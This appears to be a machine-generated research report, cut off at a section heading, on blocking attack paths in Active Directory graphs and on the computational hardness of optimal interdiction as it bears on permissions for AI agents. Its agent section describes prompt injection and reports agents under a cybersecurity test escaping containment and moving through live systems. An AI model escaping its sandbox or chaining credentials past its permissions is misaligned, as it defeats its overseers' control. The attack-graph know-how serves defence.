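# Blocking a strategic AI agent's paths through an enterprise network: does the hardness of optimal interdiction limit exact permission planning?

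## Enterprise access, AI agents and what "hard to compute" means

Network interdiction is the branch of operations research that studies how to block an opponent's routes. A defender removes a few links from a network, and the opponent sees what is left and takes the best remaining route. The defender tries to choose the links whose removal makes that route as bad as possible for the opponent. The classic applications are supply lines and smuggling routes. In computer security, the links are ways to get from one account or machine to another, and removing a link means revoking an access right or changing a setting.

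Theorists have proved that the best choice is hard to compute in several standard versions of the interdiction problem. Those proofs are now relevant to the everyday administrative decision of which logins and tools an organisation should give its autonomous AI agents.

### How one access leads to another

A large organisation gives each person or program an account, collects accounts into groups and grants rights to the groups, so that it does not have to decide separately what each person may do on each machine. It also lets some accounts and groups administer particular machines. When someone logs in to an account, the machine opens a session and holds a credential, which is data that proves the machine may act for that account.

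Active Directory is Microsoft's system for keeping these records and checking requests against them. *Detecting and mitigating Active Directory compromises*, guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from four other countries, describes it as the most widely used system of its kind in enterprise networks. An installation often holds thousands of objects, and the agencies attribute much of its weakness to relationships among them that organisations overlook. An intruder who gains control of Active Directory gets privileged access to every system and user it manages, including email and file servers. Intruders usually aim for an account in the Domain Admins group.

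Sessions are a weak point. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) explained why in *Heat-ray*, using the example of Kerberos, the main login protocol of Active Directory. When a user logs in, their machine stores a "ticket-granting ticket", which it can use to request further tickets in the user's name. An attacker who takes over the machine can use the stored ticket in the same way, and so can try to take over every other machine that user administers. Those machines store the tickets of other people with sessions on them, so the attacker can repeat the process. Dunagan and colleagues named this an identity snowball attack. It needs no flaw in Kerberos, since the machine holds the user's authority by design. In 2009 they knew of no such attack inside a large enterprise, but the Australian Signals Directorate now describes Active Directory as a routine target.

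An attack graph shows these possibilities. Its nodes are accounts, machines, groups or tools, and a directed edge from one node to another means whoever controls the first can get control of the second. The invented network below has seven nodes and seven edges.

| From | To | Why the edge exists |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's laptop | Ana's account | Ana has a session on the laptop |
| Ana's account | Helpdesk group | Ana belongs to the group |
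| Ana's account | Test machine | Ana administers the machine |
| Helpdesk group | File server | The group administers the server |
| Test machine | Omar's account | Omar logged in to fix a fault and left the session open |
| File server | Omar's account | Omar has a session on the server |
| Omar's account | Domain Admins | Omar belongs to the group |

Suppose the attacker starts at Ana's laptop, the entry node, and the target is Domain Admins. One route runs through the test machine and takes four steps. The other runs through the Helpdesk group and the file server and takes five. Ana has no permissions over Domain Admins, so a list of Ana's rights would not include it. Each of the seven arrangements looks harmless by itself. Dunagan and colleagues attributed such routes to the accumulation of locally reasonable decisions. They studied one organisation with several hundred thousand users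 and machines, and found that an attacker who compromised almost any machine could go on to compromise many others. One organisation is a small sample, though they had a good reason for it, since intruders could use this kind of data as a map.

A program called BloodHound automatically builds the graph from a live Active Directory and finds the shortest path to Domain Admins. Both defenders and attackers use it.

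### Blocking edges

Edge blocking means removing an edge from the attack graph. If Omar closes the forgotten session on the test machine, one edge disappears. Some edges have to stay because people need them for their work. For example, Ana must be able to log in to the laptop, and somebody must be a domain administrator. The edges that Dunagan and colleagues found easy to remove included rights left over from a former job, rights that an administrator had given to a very large group for one occasion, and logins by powerful accounts on ordinary machines.

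If the first and last edges in the table must stay and the defender may remove any of the other five, the defender must remove two edges, one from each route, to block every path. A minimum cut is a smallest set of edges (or one with the lowest total weight, if edges are weighted) whose removal separates the entry from the target. Six pairs qualify in this network. One pair is Omar's two sessions, and another is Ana's rights on the test machine and the Helpdesk group's rights on the file server. Both pairs contain two edges, so the edge count gives no reason to prefer either.

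Now suppose the defender's budget, the number of edges they can remove, is one. No single removal separates Ana's laptop from Domain Admins, but the defender can still lengthen the attacker's path. Removing an edge from the four-step route forces the attacker onto the five-step route, while removing one from the five-step route achieves nothing, because the attacker would take the four-step route anyway. Interdiction means choosing what to remove so that an opponent who reacts optimally does as badly as possible.

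Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game. One side commits first, and the other sees the commitment and chooses the reply that serves it best, known as its best response. Guo, Li and colleagues (2021) modelled the defence of Active Directory this way in *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*. They assume that the attacker sees every block, and point out that an intruder can collect the attack graph's edges with a scanning tool called SharpHound.

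### Two kinds of agent on one graph

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses "AI agent" to mean a model that carries out a user's task by calling tools in a loop. A tool may search a mailbox, query a database or run a command. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools in public repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. It also notes that the user who requested the task, the model that chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. A service can therefore authenticate a request correctly (establish whose credential it carries) without learning whether anyone authorised that action for that task. On the attack graph, an agent is another node,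 with edges to whatever its tools and credentials give it access to.

Such an agent can matter to a defender in two quite different situations.

In one, the agent belongs to an intruder who already has a foothold, say on Ana's laptop. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to automate intrusions with standard tools. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) relays another Unit 42 case, in which agents helped an attacker do in under ten hours what had normally taken weeks. A security vendor has an interest in such stories, but academic researchers have also measured the threat. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) tests how well language-model agents perform lateral movement, in which an attacker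 spreads from machine to machine, inside a controlled Active Directory network.

In the other situation, the agent is the organisation's own. Ana has asked it to tidy up some files, and it runs on the same laptop under the same login. It can go wrong through prompt injection, where a document or web page that it reads contains hidden instructions and it follows them instead of Ana's. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this is difficult to eliminate because a useful agent has to take up new instructions as it works, for example from a tool's documentation, and malicious instructions arrive by the same channel. An agent can also go wrong without an attacker, by pursuing its task along a route that nobody intended.

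An incident of the second sort happened in 2026. According to *The AI agents never broke in. They logged in* (2026), a syndicated article published by KESQ, the AI company Hugging Face disclosed in July that agents undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped their containment environment and reached the internet. They moved through Hugging Face's live systems for days, with no human choosing the targets. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) calls it an accidental intrusion by OpenAI. The Hacker News' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (2026) draws the lesson that agents can chain credentials and tools to get beyond their direct permissions. The path from Ana's laptop to Domain Admins is such a chain. The incident also fits both situations, because the agents were intruders to Hugging Face but, to those running the test, were their own agents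 off the intended route.

The graph is the same for an intruder and for the organisation's own agent, but the defender has more control over the agent. An intruder's foothold can be anywhere, and the defender has to remove edges from a working network whose users will complain. With its own agent, the organisation picks the entry node and sets the permissions before the agent starts. Assuming a best response is a fair description of a competent intruder with BloodHound, but for an agent that is tidying files it is a precaution against the worst case.

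The usual rule for the second situation is least privilege, which means that an identity should hold only the permissions its task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among its design principles. The argument for applying it to agents is that an agent can't use a permission it lacks, whatever the model does, whereas training only makes misuse less likely. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical guard that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, which leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit.

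They also explain why the rule is hard to follow. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, but the permissions an agent needs depend on what the user has just typed. In their example, the user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent then needs permission on the site only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the right set of permissions changes.

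### What makes a problem hard

"Hard" is a technical term here, defined using two classes of problems, P and NP. A problem is in P if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. A problem is in NP if one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. No known method solves all instances of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

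For example, a host might know which pairs of guests quarrel and want to remove as few people as possible from the guest list so that no quarrelling pair remains. Checking whether a proposed set of removals achieves this is quick, but finding the smallest such set is NP-hard. With 300 guests, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible sets.

The problem gets easier if the host will strike at most ten names. The host can pick any quarrelling pair, try removing each of the two in turn, and in each case look for another quarrelling pair. After ten rounds there are at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, cases, whether there are a hundred guests or ten thousand. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that the time may grow very fast with one chosen number, here the number of names to strike, but grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Computer scientists call this problem vertex cover, and Guo and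 colleagues use it to introduce fixed-parameter tractability. They cite a refined method whose fast-growing factor is 1.2738ᵏ for k names. At k = 50 that is about 180,000, compared with up to 2⁵⁰, roughly a million billion, for the simple method.

A small parameter does not always help this much. Suppose the host wants to seat ten guests at one table, and no two of them may quarrel. With a thousand guests, there are more than 10²³ groups of ten to try. Faster methods exist, but in all the known ones the number of guests is still raised to a power that grows with the size of the table. This problem is W[1]-hard for the size of the table, which means that theorists believe it is not fixed-parameter tractable for that parameter. The label applies to a problem together with a parameter, so the same problem may be fixed-parameter tractable for a different one.

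A host can quickly find an approximate answer by removing both guests in a quarrelling pair and repeating until no such pair is left. These pairs share no guests, and any solution must remove at least one guest from each, so this method removes at most twice as many guests as necessary. A method's approximation factor is how many times worse than the optimum its answer can be, which is two here.

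All of these labels describe how a method behaves on the worst instances as the size grows, so none of them applies to a single network. The seven-node network above is an instance of an NP-hard problem, but anyone can solve it by trying five edges. A real network is much larger, but it is also a single finite instance and may be an easy one. Guo and colleagues say of vertex cover that if the number of vertices to remove is never large in practice, the problem's NP-completeness (being both NP-hard and in NP) is irrelevant.

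The labels are also conditional on unproven assumptions. If P equaled NP, every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time method, including the yes-or-no form of the guest-list problem (whether the host can manage with ten names). Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, but the question was still open in early December 2026, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column reported on December 3 in an item on proofs of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of that conjecture on November 23. It concerns formulas built from addition and multiplication, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that it had counted as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that, according to the proof, computing the permanent, a relative of the determinant in which every term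 has a plus sign, takes more than polynomially many such operations. This does not settle whether NP-hard problems have polynomial-time methods. W[1]-hardness rests on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, so even a proof of P ≠ NP would not establish that assumption.

Researchers have proved that edge blocking is NP-hard in some forms and W[1]-hard in others. That hardness limits exact planning of an agent's permissions only if the planning problem contains one of the hard forms and the instances that organisations meet are among those that are difficult to solve. An exact plan can also fail for reasons unrelated to computing time. Several plans may be equally good by the chosen measure, as with the six minimum cuts in Ana's network, or the map may lack an edge that the agent can use.

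## The blocking game, step by step

Whether edge blocking is a hard problem depends on the rules, such as whether the attacker can choose where to start. Guo and co-authors published two versions of the game that differ on that rule. Both versions build on two older tools, one written for defenders and one for attackers.

### From Heat-ray to BloodHound

Dunagan and colleagues built Heat-ray at Microsoft Research to choose which edges to remove. Their attack graph had 351,919 nodes and about 4.5 million edges, from data they collected over eight and a half days in March 2007. The graph had no single target. They worried that an attacker might take over thousands of ordinary desktops, so they looked for a sparsest cut, a small set of edges whose removal splits the graph into two large parts. Finding the exact sparsest cut is NP-hard, so Heat-ray estimated how much each edge matters by sampling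 shortest paths and counting how many cross it.

Heat-ray then proposed 900 changes at a time. An administrator marked some as acceptable and some as not, and a learning algorithm used the answers to estimate how difficult it would be to remove each remaining edge. Ten rounds took under three hours and produced 9,000 proposals, of which 1,745 were acceptable under the researchers' guidelines. Of 1,000 randomly sampled machines, the number that gave an attacker a way to more than 1,000 others fell from 981 to 41. The researchers calculated this drop on the graph and did not observe it in a working network. Simpler rules did much worse on the same graph. One rule, which took administrative rights away from the best-connected groups and restricted logins by powerful accounts, left more than 240 such machines.

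Heat-ray never became a product. In *BloodHound*, a talk from October 2017, Robbins lists it as notable prior work and says Microsoft shut the project down because it saw no way to make money from it. Robbins and two other penetration testers (people organisations pay to break into their networks) created BloodHound. In *10-Year BloodHound Anniversary Pt. 1* (2026), a podcast from SpecterOps, the company behind the tool, the three recall spending days or weeks linking logins and administrative rights by hand into routes of eight or ten steps. A friend told Robbins that graph theory had solved this problem long ago. Robbins then adapted a script for Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard fast method for finding shortest paths, to print a route from the current machine to a domain administrator.

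The three presented BloodHound at DEF CON in August 2016. According to the conference listing for their talk, *Six Degrees of Domain Admin* (2016), testers who worked by hand saw their whole route only after they had finished, and it might not have been the shortest. BloodHound's first version had three kinds of node (users, groups and computers) and three kinds of edge (group membership, administrative rights and sessions). By 2017, according to Robbins, a job that used to take two and a half weeks took an hour.

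BloodHound measures a path by its number of steps, because a shorter path takes less time and offers fewer chances to fail. Guo and colleagues used this measure to model realistically how the attacker responds to blocked paths.

### When chance picks the entry node

In the first version, which this report calls the random-entry game, the graph G has one target and s entry nodes. The entry nodes might be the accounts of employees whose email addresses appear on the organisation's website. The attacker sends phishing emails and cannot control who falls for them, so the attack is equally likely to start at any entry node. The defender blocks a set B of at most b edges, chosen from a list of blockable edges. The attacker sees the remaining graph, G − B, and takes the shortest path to the target.

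Let dᵢ be the number of steps on the shortest remaining path from entry node i, or infinity if no path remains. The defender's problem is:

minimise (1/s) × [f(d₁) + f(d₂) + … + f(dₛ)] over all allowed sets B

where f(x) = 0.95ˣ and f(∞) = 0.

The function f turns the length of a path into a success rate, assuming each step works 95% of the time. Any other decreasing function would also fit the model. Averaging the lengths themselves would not work, because the average would become infinite if the defender cut off even one entry node.

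In Ana's network, the four-step path gives the attacker a success rate of 0.95⁴, or 0.815. Blocking that path leaves only the five-step path and lowers the rate to 0.774. Blocking the five-step path as well lowers it to zero. The second block reduces the rate by about nineteen times as much as the first, but only because the first is already in place.

### Blocking one edge at a time

Greedy blocking is a natural way to plan, but it can fail. It removes the single edge whose removal helps most and repeats until the budget runs out. Guo and colleagues give a small example of the failure. Entry nodes 10, 11 and 12 each have an edge to node 3. Node 3 has edges to nodes 1 and 2, and each of those has an edge to the target, node 0. The defender has a budget of two and can block any of the five edges that don't lead directly into the target.

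| Edges blocked | Entry nodes that still reach the target | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 11, 12 | 0.857 |
| 3 → 1 | 10, 11, 12 | 0.857 |
| 10 → 3 | 11, 12 | 0.572 |
| 10 → 3 and 11 → 3 | 12 | 0.286 |
| 3 → 1 and 3 → 2 | None | 0 |

Every path has three steps, so each entry node starts with a success rate of 0.95³, or 0.857. Blocking 3 → 1 alone gains nothing, since the route through node 2 is just as short. Blocking 10 → 3 cuts off one entry node, so greedy blocking does that first. It then cuts off a second entry node for the same reason, which uses up the budget. The average success rate is then 0.857/3, or about 0.29, whereas blocking 3 → 1 and 3 → 2 together would have reduced it to zero.

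The edges 3 → 1 and 3 → 2 are substitutes for the attacker, so blocking only one of them does not help the defender. Guo and colleagues expect such pairs in practice, for example where two different exploits lead from one machine to the next.

Greedy blocking is optimal in the random-entry game if the graph is exactly a tree. In a tree, every node except the target has one edge leading towards the target, so each entry node has a single route. A block anywhere on that route reduces the entry node's success rate to zero, so no block depends on another to be useful.

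When two blockable edges lie on the same route, every entry node that uses the outer edge also uses the one nearer the target, so blocking the nearer edge is at least as good. An optimal plan therefore needs only edges with no other blockable edge between them and the target. No entry node lies behind two of these edges, so their gains add up, and greedy blocking finds the best plan by blocking the b edges with the largest gains.

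### When the attacker picks the entry node

An attacker who has tricked several employees can start from whichever account is best placed. Guo, Ward and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, let the attacker choose both the entry node and the path, while the defender tries to minimise the success rate of the attacker's best choice. With the two greedy blocks in the table, the attacker in this chosen-entry game would start from node 12 and succeed with probability 0.857, the same as with no blocks.

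In the chosen-entry game, each edge e also has its own failure rate q(e). A path succeeds only if every step does, so its success rate is the product of 1 − q(e) over its edges.

The attacker now has to find the path with the largest product, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm finds the path with the smallest sum. Logarithms turn one problem into the other. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger number has a larger logarithm. The path with the largest product is therefore the path with the largest sum of ln(1 − q(e)), and changing the sign turns the largest sum into the smallest. So if each edge gets the length

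−ln(1 − q(e))

the attacker's best response is the shortest path. These lengths are never negative, because 1 − q(e) is at most 1, and Dijkstra's algorithm requires this.

In their tests, Guo and colleagues set the failure rate to 0.2 for sessions, because the step works only if somebody is logged in, and to 0.05 for group memberships and administrative rights. The corresponding lengths are 0.223 and 0.051. A three-step path with two sessions has length 0.498 and succeeds with probability 0.61, while a four-step path with one session has length 0.377 and succeeds with probability 0.69. An attacker who counts steps, as BloodHound does, would pick the three-step path, even though it is less likely to succeed. The defender needs to know the failure rates too, and Guo and colleagues assumed these rates rather than measuring them.

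If every edge fails 5% of the time, all the edges have the same length and the path with the fewest steps is best, as in the random-entry game. If there is also only one entry node, the two games are identical. An organisation that starts its own agent on a known laptop has only one entry node.

### Blocking with a probability

A plan that blocks a fixed set of edges is called a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a lottery over several such sets. Let B(e) be the probability that the defender blocks edge e. The defender's problem in the chosen-entry game is then:

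minimise, over all B, the largest value among all paths of the product of (1 − q(e)) × (1 − B(e))

subject to the B(e) adding up to at most b.

The length of an edge becomes −ln(1 − q(e)) − ln(1 − B(e)), so the attacker still only has to find a shortest path. An edge that the defender is certain to block has infinite length.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a network whose entry nodes are 3, 4 and 5. All three routes end with an edge that the defender can't block, from node 1 to the target. The budget is again two.

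| Route | Success rate without blocks | Edge in the lottery | Probability of a block | Success rate with the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 2 → 1 → 0 | 0.86 | 2 → 1 | 0.675 | 0.279 |
| 4 → 1 → 0 | 0.76 | 4 → 1 | 0.634 | 0.279 |
| 5 → 1 → 0 | 0.90 | 5 → 1 | 0.691 | 0.279 |

Two blocks can close only two of the three routes. The best pure strategy leaves open the route from node 4, which is the least reliable for the attacker, and the attacker succeeds with probability 0.76. The lottery also closes two routes every time, but the attacker does not know which one is open. The lottery leaves the more reliable routes open less often, so that all three give the attacker the same chance of success. That chance is 0.279, with the same two blocks.

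In *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*, Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin (2013) studied how much a lottery can help in a related game, where the opponent sends as much material as possible through a network. They proved that with b removals, the best fixed choice lets through at most b + 1 times as much as the best lottery, and that some networks reach this limit. In the three-route example, the ratio of the success rates is 2.7 with a budget of two.

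The product formula has a small flaw: it treats the blocks on a path as independent. If the defender always blocks exactly one of two edges on the same path, choosing each half the time, the path is never open, but the formula gives it a 0.25 chance of being open. This doesn't affect the example, because each route there has only one edge in the lottery.

A more important assumption is that the attacker sees the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. An attacker might learn the probabilities by watching the network. But if blocking means revoking a right, someone who runs SharpHound after the draw can see in the directory which rights are gone. BloodHound's creators say in the SpecterOps podcast that ordinary users could originally collect nearly all of this data, and that Microsoft has since restricted part of it. The assumption is easier to defend for monitoring, which Guo and colleagues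 also count as a form of blocking, because a scan of access rights would not show which sessions an administrator has decided to watch.

### Repeated attempts

The success rates above also assume that the attacker tries only once. Suppose the defender blocks an edge with probability 0.5 and makes a new random draw before each attempt. One attempt gets through with probability 0.5, but five attempts all fail with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, so at least one gets through with probability about 0.97. If the defender blocks the edge with probability p, at least one of k attempts gets through with probability 1 − pᵏ, which approaches 1 as k grows for any p below 1.

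The defender could instead draw once and keep the result, but this may be worse than not using a lottery. In the three-route example, one route is open after the draw. If hitting a block has no consequences for the attacker, they can try the routes in turn until they find the open one. The attacker's success probability, averaged over the possible draws, is then 0.84, compared with 0.76 against the best pure strategy. The lottery sometimes leaves the most reliable route open, which makes sense only if the attacker can't find out which route is open.

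Retries are less useful if a failed attempt can expose the attacker. In the example where each attempt succeeds half the time, suppose each blocked attempt has an even chance of ending the attack. The chance of success within five attempts then falls from 0.97 to 0.67. *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming* (2025) accounts for this by separating detection, which ends the attack, from failure, after which the attacker continues along other edges. For an organisation's own agent, a refused request may cause only a brief delay. If the agent can ask again, software that grants it a permission at random comes close to granting that permission outright.

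### What the games take as given

Both games assume that the graph doesn't change and that the defender and the attacker know all of it. Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, a doctoral thesis that two of the games' authors supervised, objects that real installations change constantly. Sessions are the clearest example, since they start and end as people log in and out. Dunagan and colleagues dealt with this by treating every login they had seen as a permanent edge, on the worst-case assumption that people would use the same machines again. This is a cautious way to measure risk, but a defender who relies on it may use part of the budget to block a login that would never have recurred.

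A graph can also show routes that don't exist. BloodHound's creators recall in the SpecterOps podcast that they left out rules that explicitly deny access because they hardly ever saw one in the networks they tested. Where such a rule exists, the graph may contain an edge that no attacker can use.

The budget is a fixed number of edges, and each blocked edge counts equally against it. Guo and colleagues suggest basing it on working time: if an administrator needs an hour to check, report and carry out one block, an eight-hour day gives a budget of eight. But the administrators who worked with Dunagan and colleagues often wanted to deal with many edges at once, for instance by removing a group's rights on every machine. Counting edges would treat that single decision as many separate blocks. Each edge could instead have a weight for how hard it is to block, but somebody has to supply the weights,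 and the ones Heat-ray learned misclassified about a fifth of the test edges.

The defender must also know beforehand which edges are blockable. Ngo complains that earlier work has often ignored the administrator's view on this, so a recommended set may include permissions the organisation needs. Only about a fifth of Heat-ray's proposals were acceptable, which suggests that the problem is common. The problem matters more for an optimal plan than for a list of separate suggestions, because blocks can depend on one another. In the greedy example, if the administrator refuses to remove 3 → 2, removing 3 → 1 is wasted effort.

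Finally, the game has only one target. Real networks often have several administrator accounts with full control, and Guo and colleagues merge them into a single node. This works for any set of targets that the defender considers equally bad to lose. Robbins says in the podcast that Domain Admins was never the real objective of a test, only a convenient stop on the way to something the client cared about, such as a payroll system. A defender can merge the payroll system into the target too. But if losing it would be much worse than losing a file server, the score has to reflect that difference, and neither version of the game has a score that does.

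## Why complete separation is easy and partial blocking is hard

Both versions of the game become easy to solve once the defender's budget covers a minimum cut. Removing that cut leaves the attacker no path, so the success rate is zero, the lowest possible value. Chestnut and Zenklusen (2018), in *Hardness and Approximation for Network Flow Interdiction*, make the same distinction for a related problem, in which the opponent sends as much material as possible across a network. They add that when every cut exceeds the budget, the minimum cuts may be unrelated to the best plan.

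### Finding a minimum cut

A defender can find a minimum cut by collecting paths. The first search finds any path from the entry node to the target. Each later search adds a path that shares no blockable edge with the others, rerouting earlier paths if necessary. If the searches produce c such paths, the defender needs at least c blocks, since each block can close only one of them. By Ford and Fulkerson's max-flow min-cut theorem, c blocks are also enough. The defender can place them on the edges that lead out of the part of the network that the final, unsuccessful search could still reach. In Ana's network, the searches find the two routes and then fail to add another.

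Each search takes time proportional to the number of edges. A defender with a budget of b can stop after finding b + 1 paths, because finding that many proves that the budget is too small. A budget of eight therefore requires at most nine searches, even on a graph like Heat-ray's with 4.5 million edges. If there are several entry nodes, the defender adds an artificial node with an unblockable edge to each of them and treats the new node as the only entry node.

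Sometimes no cut exists. If some path has no blockable edge, no budget is large enough.

The method also makes complete separation easy to plan only if the defender counts a single quantity, such as the hours it takes to remove each right. It then finds the cut with the lowest total, even if edges have different weights. But suppose the administrators have 20 hours and want to disturb as few users as possible. Each route might offer a choice between a slow change that affects few users and a quick one that affects many. With 20 separate routes and two removable edges on each, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to cut every route once. Chestnut and Zenklusen call this the budgeted minimum cut problem. It is NP-hard, and their approximation algorithm guarantees only a factor of 2(n − 1) on a network with n nodes. They study undirected networks, but the hardness carries over to attack graphs,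 because replacing each link with two opposite edges leaves both totals the same for every cut.

### Choosing which entry nodes to protect

If the budget is too small for a complete cut, making only half of a minimum cut can waste the budget. In the example where greedy blocking fails, removing 3 → 1 is useless without also removing 3 → 2.

For the random-entry game, a short proof using cliques shows that finding the best plan is hard. A clique is a set of vertices in an ordinary graph, every two of which are joined by an edge. For example, if a graph links guests who get on, finding ten guests who all get on means finding a clique of size ten. Finding a clique of size k is NP-hard in general and W[1]-hard when parameterized by k.

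Take any ordinary graph H with n vertices and m edges, and build an attack graph from it as follows:

- Each vertex of H becomes a node with one blockable edge to the target.
- Each edge {u, v} of H becomes an entry node with unblockable edges to u and v.
- The budget is k.

In a company, the vertices could be administrators' accounts, and each entry node could be a laptop on which two administrators have sessions. The defender can't remove the sessions but can revoke the administrator rights of k accounts.

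Blocking k edges amounts to choosing a set S of k vertices. The entry node {u, v} loses its last path exactly when u and v are both in S, so the defender cuts off as many entry nodes as H has edges with both ends in S. A set of k vertices contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the defender can cut off at most that many entry nodes. The defender reaches this maximum exactly when every pair in S is joined by an edge, that is, when S is a clique.

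Every other entry node still has a path of two steps. The average success rate is therefore f(2) multiplied by the share of entry nodes that remain connected, so the best plan cuts off as many as possible. Counting the entry nodes cut off by the best plan shows whether H has a clique of size k. The attack graph is quick to build because it has only n + m + 1 nodes and n + 2m edges. A polynomial-time method for the random-entry game would therefore solve the clique problem in polynomial time too, so the game is NP-hard. The budget equals the clique size, so a fixed-parameter method for the game with the budget as the parameter would give one for the clique problem with k as the parameter. The game is therefore W[1]-hard with respect to the budget.

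A small example has five accounts, A to E, and five laptops, each with sessions from two of the accounts: AB, AC, BC, CD and DE. The defender can revoke the rights of three accounts, and each step works 95% of the time.

| Rights revoked | Laptops cut off | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | AB, AC, BC | 0.361 |
| C, D, E | CD, DE | 0.542 |
| A, B, D | AB | 0.722 |

The best plan selects the clique A, B, C. Revoking only one account's rights protects no laptop, so a greedy method has no basis for choosing which account to start with.

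Guo and colleagues proved the same hardness for the random-entry game, which is W[1]-hard with respect to the budget even if the length of the longest attack path is constant. The proof in their appendix also starts from cliques, but turns each vertex into two nodes. A blockable edge connects the two nodes, and an unblockable edge leads on to the target, so every path has three steps. The extra step doesn't affect the count, and the construction above shows that the problem is already hard with two-step paths.

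If there is only one entry node, a fixed-parameter method works when the budget is small and the paths are short. Golovach and Thilikos found this method for a closely related problem. The clique construction has as many entry nodes as H has edges, and it is hard because one must decide which of them to protect.

### What the hardness proof assumes

W[1]-hardness would be little evidence that a problem is intractable if finding cliques were fixed-parameter tractable. The field's standard intractability assumption is that it is not, according to Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*. Until recently, this assumption also followed from a more specific conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That conjecture concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each of which names three alternatives. It held that the time to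 solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of values to choose.

OpenAI refuted the hypothesis on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic did so independently later that month. By late November, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) had reported a simpler refutation. The assumption about cliques survives because, although the hypothesis implied it, nobody has shown that it implies the hypothesis. But there is no longer support for the sharper bound that the time needed to find cliques of size k grows as the number of vertices raised to a power at least proportional to k. The clique assumption rules out a power that stays fixed as k grows, but allows one that grows more slowly than k.

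The new algorithms don't help anyone plan blocks today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large.

### Settling for a plan that is nearly the best

An administrator might accept a plan that protects almost as many laptops as possible. In the clique construction, protecting the most laptops means finding the k vertices with the most edges among them, the densest k-subgraph problem. In 2018, Chestnut and Zenklusen reported that the best known approximation guarantee was a factor of roughly n^(1/4). With 10,000 accounts, that factor is about ten, so an algorithm with that guarantee might find a plan that protects 50 laptops when the best plan protects 500.

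If the defender instead measures a plan by the attacker's success rate, a simple rule achieves an approximation factor of two. The defender revokes the rights of the k accounts with sessions on the most laptops. Every laptop that stays connected has one or two accounts that keep their rights, so adding up the number of laptops for each of those accounts counts every connected laptop once or twice. The rule makes this total as small as possible, so the number of connected laptops, and with it the success rate, is at most twice the minimum.

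The two results don't conflict. If the best plan protects 500 of 10,000 laptops, it leaves 9,500 connected. A plan that protects none leaves 10,000 connected, which is still within a factor of two. The guarantee on the success rate is therefore useful only if the best plan protects more than half of the laptops. It also requires every path to have the same length, which isn't the case in real networks.

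### Lengthening one attacker's path

With a single entry node, the defender has no choice of which entry nodes to cut off and can only make the path longer. In shortest-path interdiction, the defender removes b edges to make the shortest remaining path as long as possible. This problem is also hard, although the clique proof does not apply to it. Lee (2016), in *Improved Hardness for Cut, Interdiction, and Firefighter Problems*, credits Ball, Golden and Vohra with proving it NP-hard in 1989. Guo and colleagues cite a 1995 proof by Bar-Noy, Khuller and Schieber.

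Approximating the best length is also hard. Khachiyan and colleagues proved, according to Lee, that no polynomial-time method can guarantee an approximation factor below two unless P equals NP. If the best blocks would force the attacker to take at least six steps, a method with a factor of two could leave a path of three.

Lee went further and ruled out every constant factor. Suppose some choice of b blocks forces a path of length l. For infinitely many values of l, it is NP-hard to find b blocks that force even a certain constant multiple of √l steps. For any constant c, it is also NP-hard to get within a factor of c of the best length, even with up to c times as many blocks. Lee proves this for removing nodes and notes that it also holds for removing edges in directed graphs without cycles, so banning cycles in the attack graph would not make the problem easy.

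When Lee published these results, they depended on the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game has variables, each with a few possible values, and constraints between pairs of variables. In each constraint, any value of one variable allows exactly one value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some choice of values satisfies nearly all the constraints from games in which no choice satisfies more than a small fraction.

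OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026, along with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify, so Lee's results now depend only on the assumption that P ≠ NP. The proof is one of 372 results described in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists a separate proof that vertex cover, the guest-list problem, is NP-hard to approximate within any fixed factor below two. Unless P = NP, the host's method of removing both guests in each quarrelling pair therefore achieves the best possible constant factor.

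### Fixing the length instead of the budget

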